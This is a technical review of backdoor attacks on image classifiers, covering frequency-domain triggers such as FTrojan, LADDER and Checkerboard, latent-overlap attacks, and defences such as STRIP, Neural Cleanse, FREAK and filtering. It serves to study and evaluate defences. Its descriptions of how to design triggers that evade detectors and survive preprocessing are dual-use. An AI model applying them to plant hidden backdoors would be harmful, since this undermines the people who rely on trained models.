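# Do Frequency-Hidden and Latent-Overlapping Backdoors Evade Current Defences?

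## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean to hide one?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Most research on backdoors (also called "trojans") concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take an image and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. Defenders look for traces that backdoors leave, and attackers then design backdoors without those traces. The attacks in this report hide the trigger in fine image detail, make the network's inner layers represent triggered images much like ordinary ones, or try to do both.

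The standard example involves road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find signs in photographs taken from a car and to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant a backdoor they copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training set. The resulting model classed 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On untouched images it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained honestly. The authors also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

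Those two percentages are the basic measures of any attack. The attack success rate (ASR), here 90.3%, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Benign accuracy (BA), here 89.3%, is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes them as probabilities over test images x with true label y: BA = P[f(x) = y] and ASR = P[f(T(x)) = t], where f is the model, T adds the trigger and t is the target class. BA means little unless compared with the honest model's accuracy, because the gap between them (0.7 points here) is all that a victim could notice. A careful test of ASR leaves out images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even without a backdoor.

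Later work mostly uses plain classifiers on small images, where the numbers are higher. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues put a white 4×4-pixel square in the corner of 32×32 images from GTSRB, a German dataset of 43 kinds of road sign. They measured an ASR of 97.40% and a BA of 96.51%, compared with the clean model's accuracy of 96.83%.

### Who controls what

In the data-poisoning setting, the attacker alters part of the training data, for instance by posting doctored pictures where someone will collect them. The victim then trains the model, choosing the network and the training procedure, and the attacker can't change either. The defender has the whole training set, control over training, and the finished model, but doesn't know which images are poisoned.

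In the supply-chain setting, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A customer pays an outside firm to train a network, or a developer downloads a trained one and adapts it. The attacker can choose the data, change the training objective or set weights by hand, but the model must pass the customer's accuracy check on images the attacker hasn't seen. The defender gets the weights and usually has a small set of clean images, but never sees the poisoned training data. Adapting a downloaded model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

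How an attacker plants a backdoor is a separate question from how much of training the attacker controls. Gu and colleagues planted theirs by poisoning data, but the attacker they describe controls the whole of training. An attack that needs only poisoned data also works when the attacker controls training, whereas one that needs control of training works only in the supply-chain setting. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes attacks of the second kind that add a penalty to the training objective, so that triggered images end up with internal features close to those of benign ones. *WaveAttack* (Xia, Yue and colleagues) likewise assumes an attacker with complete control over the training data and the model's implementation. When the attacker controls training, defeating a defence that filters training sets is of doubtful practical value,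 because the victim has no training set to filter.

### Frequency in an image

Frequency in an image means how quickly brightness or colour changes from one pixel to the next. A clear sky is nearly all low frequency, while hair, gravel and the edges of letters contain high frequencies. A frequency transform converts the pixel values into the strength of the patterns at each frequency. No information is lost, because the reverse transform returns the same pixels.

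The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves that cross the whole picture, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and offset. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression relies on, is similar but uses only cosines. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) arranges the cosine coefficients in a square map, with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right. Most of the energy of a natural image is in the low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) points out, so the bottom right of such a map is nearly empty. A wavelet transform uses short patterns that each cover only part of the picture, so each coefficient corresponds to a place as well as a frequency.

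According to Xia and colleagues, high-frequency detail is attractive to an attacker because people are insensitive to it but networks can learn from it. Their attack uses the Haar wavelet, which is the simplest wavelet and can be worked by hand. Its low-pass filter L adds two neighbouring pixels, its high-pass filter H subtracts one from the other, and both divide the result by √2. Applying one filter across the rows and one down the columns gives four combinations, so a block of 2×2 pixels yields four coefficients. For example, a block might have brightness values of 100 and 104 in its top row and 98 and 110 in its bottom row, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

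| Coefficient | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | (100 + 104 + 98 + 110) / 2 | 206 | Overall brightness (twice the average) |
| LH | (−100 + 104 − 98 + 110) / 2 | 8 | Change from left to right |
| HL | (−100 − 104 + 98 + 110) / 2 | 2 | Change from top to bottom |
| HH | (100 − 104 − 98 + 110) / 2 | 4 | Difference between the two diagonals |

(Some authors swap the names LH and HL.) To recover a pixel, we add the four coefficients, each with the sign that pixel has in the coefficient's row of the table, and halve the sum. For the top-left pixel, this gives (206 − 8 − 2 + 4) / 2 = 100, its original value.

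Suppose HH rises by d while the other three coefficients stay the same. HH enters the sum with a plus sign for the top-left and bottom-right pixels and a minus sign for the other two, so the first pair rises by d/2 and the second pair falls by d/2. With d = 4, the block becomes 102 and 102 over 96 and 112. The average brightness is still 103, and every row and column has the same total as before. The only change is a faint checkerboard at the finest scale the image can hold. Image files store whole numbers, so if d is below 1, each pixel moves by less than half a level and rounding removes the change.

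The usual measure of how much a trigger disturbs a picture is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It is computed from the mean squared error (MSE) between the clean and altered images over all pixels: PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE). A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original. If every block of an image has its HH raised by 4, every pixel changes by 2, the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is about 42 dB. Doubling d lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. A 4×4 patch that shifts each of its sixteen pixels by 128 levels in a 32×32 image gives an MSE of 256 and a PSNR of about 24 dB. A high PSNR indicates that a trigger is hard to see, but it is weak evidence that the trigger will escape detection, because computing PSNR requires the clean original, which a defender normally doesn't have.

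### What it means to overlap

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Researchers usually call the list just before the final layer the latent representation. In the handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used in a preliminary experiment, that list has 512 entries. Each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, which the final layer divides into regions, one per class.

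After the attack on the road-sign model, most of the training images labelled "speed limit" do show speed limits, but some show stop signs with a yellow square. The model places the genuine ones in the speed-limit region because of what is printed on the sign, and the others because of the square. The two groups can therefore occupy different parts of the region, and they often form two distinct clouds. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) states that a family of defences assumes this pattern, in which the target class splits into separate clusters of clean and poisoned samples while every other class forms a single cluster.

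The clouds are separable if some surface through the space leaves most of the poisoned points on one side and most of the clean points on the other. In the easiest case, the two centres are far apart in some direction compared with the width of either cloud, and a flat surface is enough. The clouds overlap if no surface separates them much better than guessing. The trigger can still work when they overlap. A triggered stop sign still has to move from the stop-sign cloud into the speed-limit region, but the attacker wants it to land among the genuine speed-limit signs instead of off to one side.

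Whether two clouds overlap can also depend on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted 2,000 random training samples, with a poisoning rate of 0.1, at shallow, middle and deep layers. Under a BadNets attack that shifts every class to another one, clean and poisoned samples were separate at layers 6 and 10 but merged deeper in the network. Under WaNet, which slightly warps the image as its trigger, most layers showed no clear separation. The plots used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. Visible clusters in a t-SNE plot are decent evidence of separation, but their absence is weak evidence of overlap, because the reduction can hide a direction that separates the points.

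### Scoring a detector

A sample detector decides whether a training image or incoming query carries a trigger, while a model detector decides whether a finished model contains a backdoor. For both, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever passes a threshold, so loosening the threshold raises both rates.

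A TPR should therefore be reported with its FPR, because even a small FPR can mean that most alarms are false. If one query in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector with an FPR of 1% raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most poisoned items at a low FPR. For example, if a tenth of the clean images score as more suspicious than every poisoned image, and the rest score as less suspicious than all of them, the AUROC is 0.90, but the detector catches no poisoned images at an FPR of 1%.

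### What a defence can inspect

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to compute a suspect image's frequency spectrum and compare it with those of clean photographs. Clean photographs normally have little energy in the high-frequency corner of the spectrum, so a trigger that adds energy there appears as an excess, even if nobody could see it in the picture.

Other defences use the model to find the suspicious part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients of a class score at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map of the regions behind a prediction. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the hottest region, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often the model's prediction changes to the suspect class. Any large patch can disrupt a prediction by covering parts of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with the region's contents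 replaced by noise or another inert pattern. Its average true-positive rate was 96.22%, with a false-positive rate of 4.64%. The method assumes that the trigger occupies one small area, which is not true of a pattern spread thinly across the whole image.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with many random clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary. In the paper's worked example, the prediction for a handwritten 8 changes nearly every time it is blended with another digit, but an 8 with the trigger is always classified as 7, the target class. *STRIP* measures this variation using Shannon entropy, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ over the class probabilities yᵢ, averaged over the blended copies (100 in the main experiments). Low entropy suggests that the image contains a trigger.

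The defender sets STRIP's threshold using only clean images, by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and choosing the cut-off that would reject, say, 1% of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 bits, and a cut-off of 0.28 caught every triggered image tested at that 1% FPR. STRIP did worst with a small square trigger on handwritten digits, where it missed 1.85% of triggered images. Gao and colleagues say the method depends on the trigger working on any input. If the trigger works only on images from certain classes, blending can disrupt it, and they say STRIP cannot detect such backdoors without triggered samples to study.

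A defence can also examine the activations directly by running images through the model, recording their latent representations, and searching each class for a second cluster or for outliers. Spectral Signatures, for example, looks for outliers by scoring each sample on how far it lies from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most. Both kinds of detector need poisoned and clean samples to be separated in latent space, and overlapping attacks try to remove that separation. This approach builds on the earlier road-sign experiments, in which Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

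Neural Cleanse needs no triggered images because it tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest patch that turns clean images of every other class into that one, on the reasoning that a backdoor provides a shortcut and so the target class will need an unusually small patch. Formally they look for a mask m, which says how far to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ, and they minimise

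loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. The first term rewards patches that make the model answer t, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of the mask. After repeating this for every class they compute an anomaly index: the distance of each mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A class whose mask is unusually small and whose index exceeds 2 counts as infected.

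All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all six clean counterparts scored below 2. On the German road signs, the search recovered a mask of size 14.71, where the true trigger had size 16. However, twelve models is a small sample for estimating a TPR or an FPR. The method also assumes that the trigger covers few pixels. Gao and colleagues note that large triggers evade it, and a change to HH in every block alters the entire image.

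Finally, a defender can examine the weights. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an erasure defence, which tries to remove a backdoor whether or not anyone has detected one. The defence runs clean images through the model, deletes neurons from the least active upwards until accuracy starts to fall, and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data. The pruning targets neurons that only the trigger activates. Retraining is necessary because an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the normal task. Some later methods need only the weights and no images. Xu and Koffas describe one that deletes channels whose weights could amplify a small change in their input unusually strongly.

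These inspections rest on different assumptions, so evading one doesn't show that an attack evades the others. Xu and Koffas observe that WaNet's warping is invisible to people and gets past Neural Cleanse but introduces marked separation among the network's internal features. Adap-Patch avoids that separation but uses a patch that people can see. Xu and Koffas ran twelve attacks against seventeen defences and found that attacks built for stealth in the image or in latent space were still vulnerable to defences that work on the weights. They suspect that the different stealth goals conflict, because a trigger that changes the pixels less has to produce features with more influence on the output. The Haar arithmetic fixes how much each pixel changes but doesn't limit how much the activations change in response.

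## Can a trigger hidden in image frequencies be detected or filtered out?

A trigger hidden in an image's fine detail, or high frequencies, is hard for people to see but can stand out in the frequency spectrum, because the average power of natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. Blurring and JPEG compression remove fine detail first, so either can destroy the trigger. Moving it to lower frequencies protects it from both and hides it among more natural variation, but a large change there becomes visible.

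"Stealthy" can mean that people can't see a frequency trigger, that a detector can't find it in the spectrum, or that it still works after filtering.

### The 2021 detector and the trigger built against it

Zeng, Park and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight published triggers, and found excess high-frequency energy in all eight. Most of those triggers were not designed with frequency in mind. A pasted patch adds high-frequency energy because it has sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture adds it by making neighbouring pixels less alike. Even a smile added by a generative network left traces, because such networks build large images by enlarging small ones.

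They then trained a detector without showing it any real triggers. They made damaged copies of clean images by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. They converted the clean and damaged images to cosine coefficients and trained a network to tell them apart. Across three datasets, this network caught an average of 98.50% of images carrying real triggers. The conversion raised the detection rate for BadNets images on CIFAR-10 from 1.38% with raw pixels to 90.50%.

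The 98.50% is a true-positive rate. Half of the test images were clean, so the paper's overall accuracies imply false-positive rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on German road signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and then tested on the road signs still caught at least 96% of the images with each kind of trigger, but it also flagged 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 damaged copies cut that to about 17%, though the detector then caught only 45.67% of images with the Blend trigger, a faint cartoon laid over the whole picture.

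Having shown that existing triggers were easy to find, Zeng and colleagues tried to make one that wasn't. Blurring an ordinary trigger didn't work well. Random patches and natural pictures that had passed through a low-pass filter (one that keeps only the low frequencies) reached an average ASR of 75.54%, and the model's benign accuracy fell to 76.29%, against 85.50% for the clean baseline. Ideally, the attacker would search for the trigger δ that minimises

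Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, t; θ(δ)) + λΩ(δ)

where L is the classification loss, t is the target class, θ(δ) stands for the weights that result from training on data poisoned with δ, and Ω measures how rough the trigger is. Every candidate would need its own training run, so they took a shortcut. They started from an ordinary trained network, worked out which small changes would push images towards another class, smoothed those changes and accumulated them into one trigger. The result had an ASR of 97.25% and a benign accuracy of 84.54%, with no visible excess at high frequencies.

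The detector could adapt too, but how well depended on the trigger used to train it. After further training on one crudely filtered trigger, it recognised that trigger with 95.67% accuracy but failed on the others. After training on the optimised smooth trigger, it recognised that one with 82.49% accuracy and caught an average of 89.37% of images with filtered triggers it had never seen. The proposed explanation is that images with the optimised trigger lie closest to clean images in the detector's last layer, so a boundary that separates those from clean images also separates the cruder ones. This is sensible, and it suggests that defenders should train on the hardest trigger available. But the unseen triggers were similar to the training one, since all of them were made by low-pass filtering.

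### Where later attacks put the trigger

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* introduces FTrojan, an attack that needs only poisoned training data. FTrojan separates an image's colour from its brightness and changes only the colour, to which human eyes are less sensitive. It divides the colour channels into blocks, takes the cosine transform of each block, and adds a fixed amount to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient. This adds a very faint ripple across the whole image. Over five datasets, ASR averaged 98.78% and benign accuracy fell by 0.56 points. PSNR was 40.9 dB on both CIFAR-10 and the German road-sign dataset.

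Wang and colleagues combined a higher and a lower frequency in the trigger because they expected the mixture to be more robust than either alone. They say that a higher-frequency trigger is harder to see but easier for a low-pass filter to erase, while a lower-frequency one resists filtering but can become visible if it is strong.

FTrojan was tested against five existing defences. Neural Cleanse gave the two infected models anomaly indices of 1.62 and 1.85, below its threshold of 2. STRIP caught 2.0% of triggered road signs while rejecting 4.1% of clean ones, which is worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, it caught 22.6% of triggered images while rejecting 10.95% of clean ones. ABS, which stimulates neurons one at a time to look for any that force a particular class, found none. Februus, which cuts out the region that most influenced a prediction and repaints it, left the attack success rate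 above 70% and reduced benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.42% to 10.60%. NAD, which tries to erase the backdoor from the model, hardly changed the attack success rate.

Most of this is unsurprising, because Neural Cleanse and Februus look for a small patch, which FTrojan doesn't have, and none of the five defences examines an image's frequencies. Wang and colleagues also tried existing anomaly-detection methods as a frequency-domain defence and found them ineffective. But such methods have no examples of triggers to learn from, whereas the 2021 detector had learned from thousands of damaged images.

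Other attackers chose their frequencies differently. Hammoud and Ghanem, in *Check Your Other Door!* (2021), picked the trigger's frequencies using a Fourier heatmap, which shows how much a small wave at each frequency disturbs a network's predictions. FIBA, which Feng and colleagues designed for medical images in 2022, blends the strengths of a second picture's low-frequency waves into those of the clean image, leaving the positions of the waves unchanged. DUBA, from *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2024) by Gao, Chen and colleagues, uses a wavelet transform to insert the fine detail of a trigger picture, then mixes the result with the clean image in the Fourier and cosine domains to reduce the traces. Its trigger is weaker in training than at test time.

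### The move to low frequencies

LFBA (2024) and its successor LADDER were designed more carefully to survive filtering. Both restrict the trigger to low frequencies and search for a good one without access to the victim's model. LFBA uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. *LADDER*, presented by Liu, Qiao and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, uses an evolutionary search instead.

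Each candidate trigger in LADDER specifies three frequencies per colour channel, all within roughly the lowest 18% of the spectrum, and the amount to add at each. The search scores each candidate on how well a stand-in network learns the backdoor, how large the change is, and how close its frequencies are to zero. It keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all three scores, recombines and mutates them, and favours those nearest to the attacker's stated preferences. Liu and colleagues found that minimising a weighted sum of the three scores instead made the outcome depend heavily on the weights. In their CIFAR-10 test, the balance between strength and stealth swung from one extreme to the other within a narrow range of settings.

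The low-frequency triggers had an attack success rate above 99% on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 44.8 dB, compared with 41.2 dB for FTrojan in the same test, so using low frequencies didn't make the trigger more conspicuous by that measure.

The most informative experiment ran the same search in different parts of the spectrum. After a 3×3 Gaussian blur, the ASR was 5.92% for triggers from the high frequencies, 11.79% for those from the middle and 95.17% for those from the low frequencies. When the search could use the whole spectrum, the result was 6.32%. So the robustness comes from the restriction to low frequencies, and the evolutionary search doesn't find it unaided. Over eight operations (two strengths each of Gaussian blur, Wiener filtering, brightening and JPEG compression) the low-frequency version averaged 90.23%. The corresponding average for FTrojan is 24%. (The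 paper prints 32.63%, which also counts the result without any preprocessing.)

LADDER's claim to be hidden in the spectrum as well has weaker support. The cosine transform in the paper preserves the total size of a change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, so a trigger that is small in pixels is equally small in the spectrum, and the same number measures both kinds of stealth. Liu and colleagues also show the difference between the spectra of a clean image and its poisoned copy, which is almost black for LADDER and has bright spots for its rivals. But computing this difference, like computing PSNR, requires the clean original. The difference image doesn't test whether a detector could judge a suspect image's coefficients to be unusual for a photograph. A small change to the low-frequency coefficients may well escape notice, because they vary a great deal from one photograph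 to the next.

### Does a detector recognise a trigger it hasn't seen?

Hammoud and Ghanem, who had earlier designed an attack that used heatmaps to choose frequencies, later worked with Bibi and Torr on a detector called FREAK (2023). FREAK perturbs the strengths of a suspect image's Fourier components and measures how much the model's top class score changes. It flags the image if this sensitivity is improbable compared with that of a small set of clean images. It can therefore detect a trigger that adds little energy, as long as the model's sensitivity to the relevant frequencies is unusual.

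Yet FREAK did poorly against a trigger made only of high frequencies. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) brightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 levels out of 255. In the Haar arithmetic of the previous section, this adds 20 to HH in every 2×2 block and leaves the other three coefficients unchanged. The PSNR is about 28 dB. The attack is "clean-label", meaning the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in the target class and never changes a label. With the trigger in 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the ASR was 95.72%. FREAK caught 49.05% of triggered images at an FPR of 13.86%, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it caught 30.08% at an FPR of 6.79%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being too weak to produce the strong anomaly that FREAK relies on.

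That doesn't make the trigger hard to detect, and the derivation of the pattern suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues ask which change δ, of limited strength at each pixel, moves images furthest compared with how much natural images already vary in that direction. If Σ is the covariance of natural images, the answer maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and use the same pattern g in all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise becomes

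λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, the second over single pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each term is largest when every pixel is at an extreme and all its neighbours are at the opposite one, which is a checkerboard.

But this calculation uses Fisher's discriminant ratio, which measures how well the best linear test can separate two groups. The attacker picks the pattern that, under these assumptions, a linear test on the pixels can most easily separate from natural variation. This is meant to let the victim's network learn the pattern from very few examples, but it also means that a defender who looked for the pattern could find it.

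Yang and colleagues built most of such a test, though they used it to clean images. Their method multiplies the image by the checkerboard pattern and averages the result to measure how strongly the pattern is present, then subtracts that much of it before classification. In an ordinary photograph, the fine contrasts should nearly cancel, giving an average close to zero, while the trigger contributes up to 10 levels. This average would probably detect the trigger far better than FREAK does, provided that the attacker used exactly this pattern.

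It was less successful as a cleaning method. It reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 50.04% without lowering benign accuracy, but doubling the trigger's strength at test time brought the ASR back to 89.19%. This is surprising, because the subtraction should cancel the pattern at any strength, except in pixels already close to black or white. The trigger can't push those pixels any further, so the subtraction no longer matches what the attacker added. A stronger trigger reaches those limits more often, which may be why the subtraction fails to remove it.

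Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured transfer between triggers directly. They had found that compressing the images before training disables FTrojan, but that the attack works again if the attacker also controls the compression software and makes it use extra bits for areas with a lot of fine detail. They also designed an attack that preserves more detail in alternate squares of a grid, so that the uneven image quality becomes the trigger. To test whether these attacks leave a mark in the spectrum, they trained a linear detector on log Fourier magnitudes and tested it on held-out images.

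The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images that the detector passes, so guessing scores 50%. A detector trained on the revived FTrojan scored 58.7% on new images with the same attack. Detectors trained and tested on the same grid attack did better, scoring 86.9% for a coarse 2×2 grid and 71.0% for a finer 8×8 one. The detector trained on the 8×8 grid scored 60.5% on the 2×2 grid and 52.5% on the revived FTrojan, which is barely above chance.

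The detector scored 58.7% on the same attack it was trained on, so the low score isn't a failure to transfer. One reason may be that Li and colleagues also compressed clean images unevenly, using settings borrowed from poisoned ones, so extra fine detail alone didn't mark an image as poisoned. The detector's simplicity may also have contributed. A linear test on Fourier strengths, for example, ignores the positions of the waves, so it can't use the fact that FTrojan's ripple is always in the same position. Li and colleagues warn that this one detector's limited transfer doesn't show that the attack would resist every detector a defender might adapt to it, and that a trigger nobody can see may still be statistically detectable.

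These results are consistent with those from 2021. A spectral detector can recognise triggers that resemble its training examples, and training on a hard example widens the range of triggers it can detect. But it should not be expected to recognise a trigger built on a different principle, and a defender usually doesn't know which principle the attacker used.

### Blurring, compression and band filtering

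A defender can use filtering without recognising the trigger, because the filter only has to damage it. However, the same filter also damages clean images, which lowers benign accuracy. The LADDER and Checkerboard papers test blurring and JPEG compression. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) uses a more elaborate filter, which first shrinks and re-enlarges an image and then, if necessary, removes one band of frequencies. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with figures before and after filtering where the papers provide them.

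| Trigger | Treatment | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 92.5 → 67.8 | 99.8 → 6.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| FTrojan | JPEG, quality 90 | 92.5 → 89.2 | 99.8 → 9.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| DUBA | JPEG, quality 90 | 92.0 → 88.3 | 100.0 → 11.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| FIBA | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 91.1 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 94.5 | Liu and colleagues |
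| LADDER | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 92.8 → 66.4 | 100.0 → 95.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| LADDER | JPEG, quality 50 | 92.8 → 76.1 | 100.0 → 79.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Checkerboard, single pixels | Gaussian blur, 3×3, σ = 1 | 94.6 → 93.1 | 95.7 → 0.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Checkerboard, single pixels | JPEG, quality 85 | 94.6 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 0.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Checkerboard, 2×2 blocks | Gaussian blur, 3×3, σ = 1 | 93.1 after | 70.8 after | Yang and colleagues |
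| Checkerboard, 2×2 blocks | JPEG, quality 85 | 92.4 after | 47.5 after | Yang and colleagues |
| Smooth trigger of 2021 | Resizing and band filtering | 94.4 → 88.4 | 99.7 → 1.6 | Miah and Bi |

Light compression is enough to disable FTrojan and DUBA, but it lowers accuracy by three or four points. Blurring barely affects the low-frequency triggers of FIBA and LADDER, though such triggers can have other weaknesses. Brightening the image by 10%, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut FIBA's ASR to 44.19%, although LADDER's stayed at 91.94%.

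The checkerboard trigger shows why a filter's strength matters. A 3×3 average centred on a brightened pixel covers five brightened pixels and four darkened ones, so a ninth of the trigger remains. A 5×5 average covers thirteen and twelve, leaving a twenty-fifth. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 65.07% after the 3×3 filter and 1.18% after the 5×5 filter, with benign accuracies of 93.00% and 88.41%. Gaussian blur was just as sensitive to its width, σ. The ASR was 95.97% at σ = 0.5 pixels and 0.67% at σ = 1 pixel.

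Yang and colleagues then made the squares of the checkerboard two pixels wide. This halves the frequency in each direction, so much more of the pattern survives a blur. But they also raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. With 20 poisoned images and no filtering, the wider pattern reached an ASR of 33.93%, compared with 95.72% for the original. The wider pattern is more robust but harder to learn, so the attacker needs more poisoned data or a stronger trigger. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised the wider pattern's ASR to 99.84% after the blur and 98.44% after JPEG compression at quality 85. Doubling the original pattern's strength changed neither result.

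Filtering only the queries leaves the backdoor in the model, where a stronger trigger may still activate it. In the data-poisoning setting, a victim can also filter the training images, so that the model never learns the trigger properly. Storing and sending pictures in compressed form already does much of this filtering. Li and colleagues compressed all images, clean and poisoned, before training and testing. With a neural compression method, FTrojan's ASR was 12.53% on CIFAR-10, 30.61% on German road signs and 31.16% on a set of faces. With JPEG 2000, it was 12.35% on CIFAR-10. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, an ASR near 10% may mean there is no backdoor, if the count includes images that already belong to the target class. WaNet's warping held up better, with an ASR of 77.58% on CIFAR-10.

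An attacker who controls the compression can get round this. The revived FTrojan had an ASR of 94.91% on CIFAR-10. On road-sign images, its ASR fell to between 10.83% and 25.56%, depending on JPEG quality, when Li and colleagues compressed the images a second time. Their grid attack, whose trigger comes from the compression itself, kept an ASR of between 73% and 97%. The revived FTrojan is therefore a threat only if the victim uses the attacker's files more or less unchanged, which is quite a strong condition when recompression is so easy.

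The accuracy lost to filtering varies widely in the table. A 3×3 blur lowered benign accuracy by about 25 points in the LADDER paper's tests and by less than two in the Checkerboard paper's. The blurs may differ in width, but the gap more likely depends on whether the network was trained on filtered images. A network can adjust to filtering during training, but one that has only seen sharp images does badly on blurred ones. The compression study supports this explanation, since a clean CIFAR-10 model trained on compressed images still scored 93.57%. If so, a victim who trains the model can filter much more heavily than a customer who receives a finished one, and in the supply-chain setting blurring lowers accuracy so much that it is barely practical.

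Lite-BD is for customers who can only send queries to a model and read its answers. It shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. If the model's answer stays the same, Lite-BD divides the image's Fourier spectrum into concentric rings, removes one ring at a time and queries the model again. A changed answer suggests that the missing ring contained the trigger. If removing any of several rings changes the answer, Lite-BD removes the highest-frequency one, because this does the least harm to the image's content. If none does, it returns the original image. The danger is that filtering a clean image could cause the model to misclassify it.

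This approach can reach low frequencies, which blurring leaves intact. In Miah and Bi's breakdown on 1,000 random images with the smooth trigger of 2021, resizing alone left the ASR at 94.4%, band filtering alone reduced it to 21.1%, and the two together reduced it to 11.1%. (Their main comparison gives the 1.6% in the table.) Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.9% to 7.2%, while benign accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2%. Accuracy dropped more on other datasets, to 82.6% on road signs and 73.4% on pictures of clothing. Miah and Bi didn't test FTrojan, FIBA, DUBA or LADDER. The outcome for LADDER is especially hard to predict because its trigger shares the lowest frequencies with most of the image's content, so removing them could destroy the picture along with the trigger.

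### Which part of the claim survives

The claim that people can't see these triggers has the best support, though much of the evidence is PSNR, which is a poor substitute for having people look at the images because it ignores where the changes are. In the LADDER paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch scores 36.7 dB, well above FIBA at 29.7 dB and DUBA at 29.4 dB, yet the patch is the one anyone can spot. Still, FTrojan and LADDER both exceed 40 dB with changes spread thinly over the picture, so it's reasonable to accept that people would miss them.

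These attacks evade a spectral detector only when it has trained on the wrong examples or is too simple. A defender who knows the kind of trigger can often do much better than one who doesn't. The case for invisibility is strongest for low-frequency triggers, because natural variation helps hide them, but even the smooth trigger of 2021 became detectable once the detector had trained on it.

Whether a trigger survives preprocessing depends largely on its frequency. High-frequency triggers mostly fail, often after mild compression that has little downside for the defender. Low-frequency triggers survive blurring and JPEG compression, but the one that Miah and Bi tested against a band filter did not survive it. LADDER comes closest to having all three kinds of stealth at once. Two experiments could overturn that assessment, one training a detector on LADDER's own images and the other applying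 a band filter to the lowest frequencies.

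## Why do poisoned samples stand out inside a network, and can an attack prevent it?

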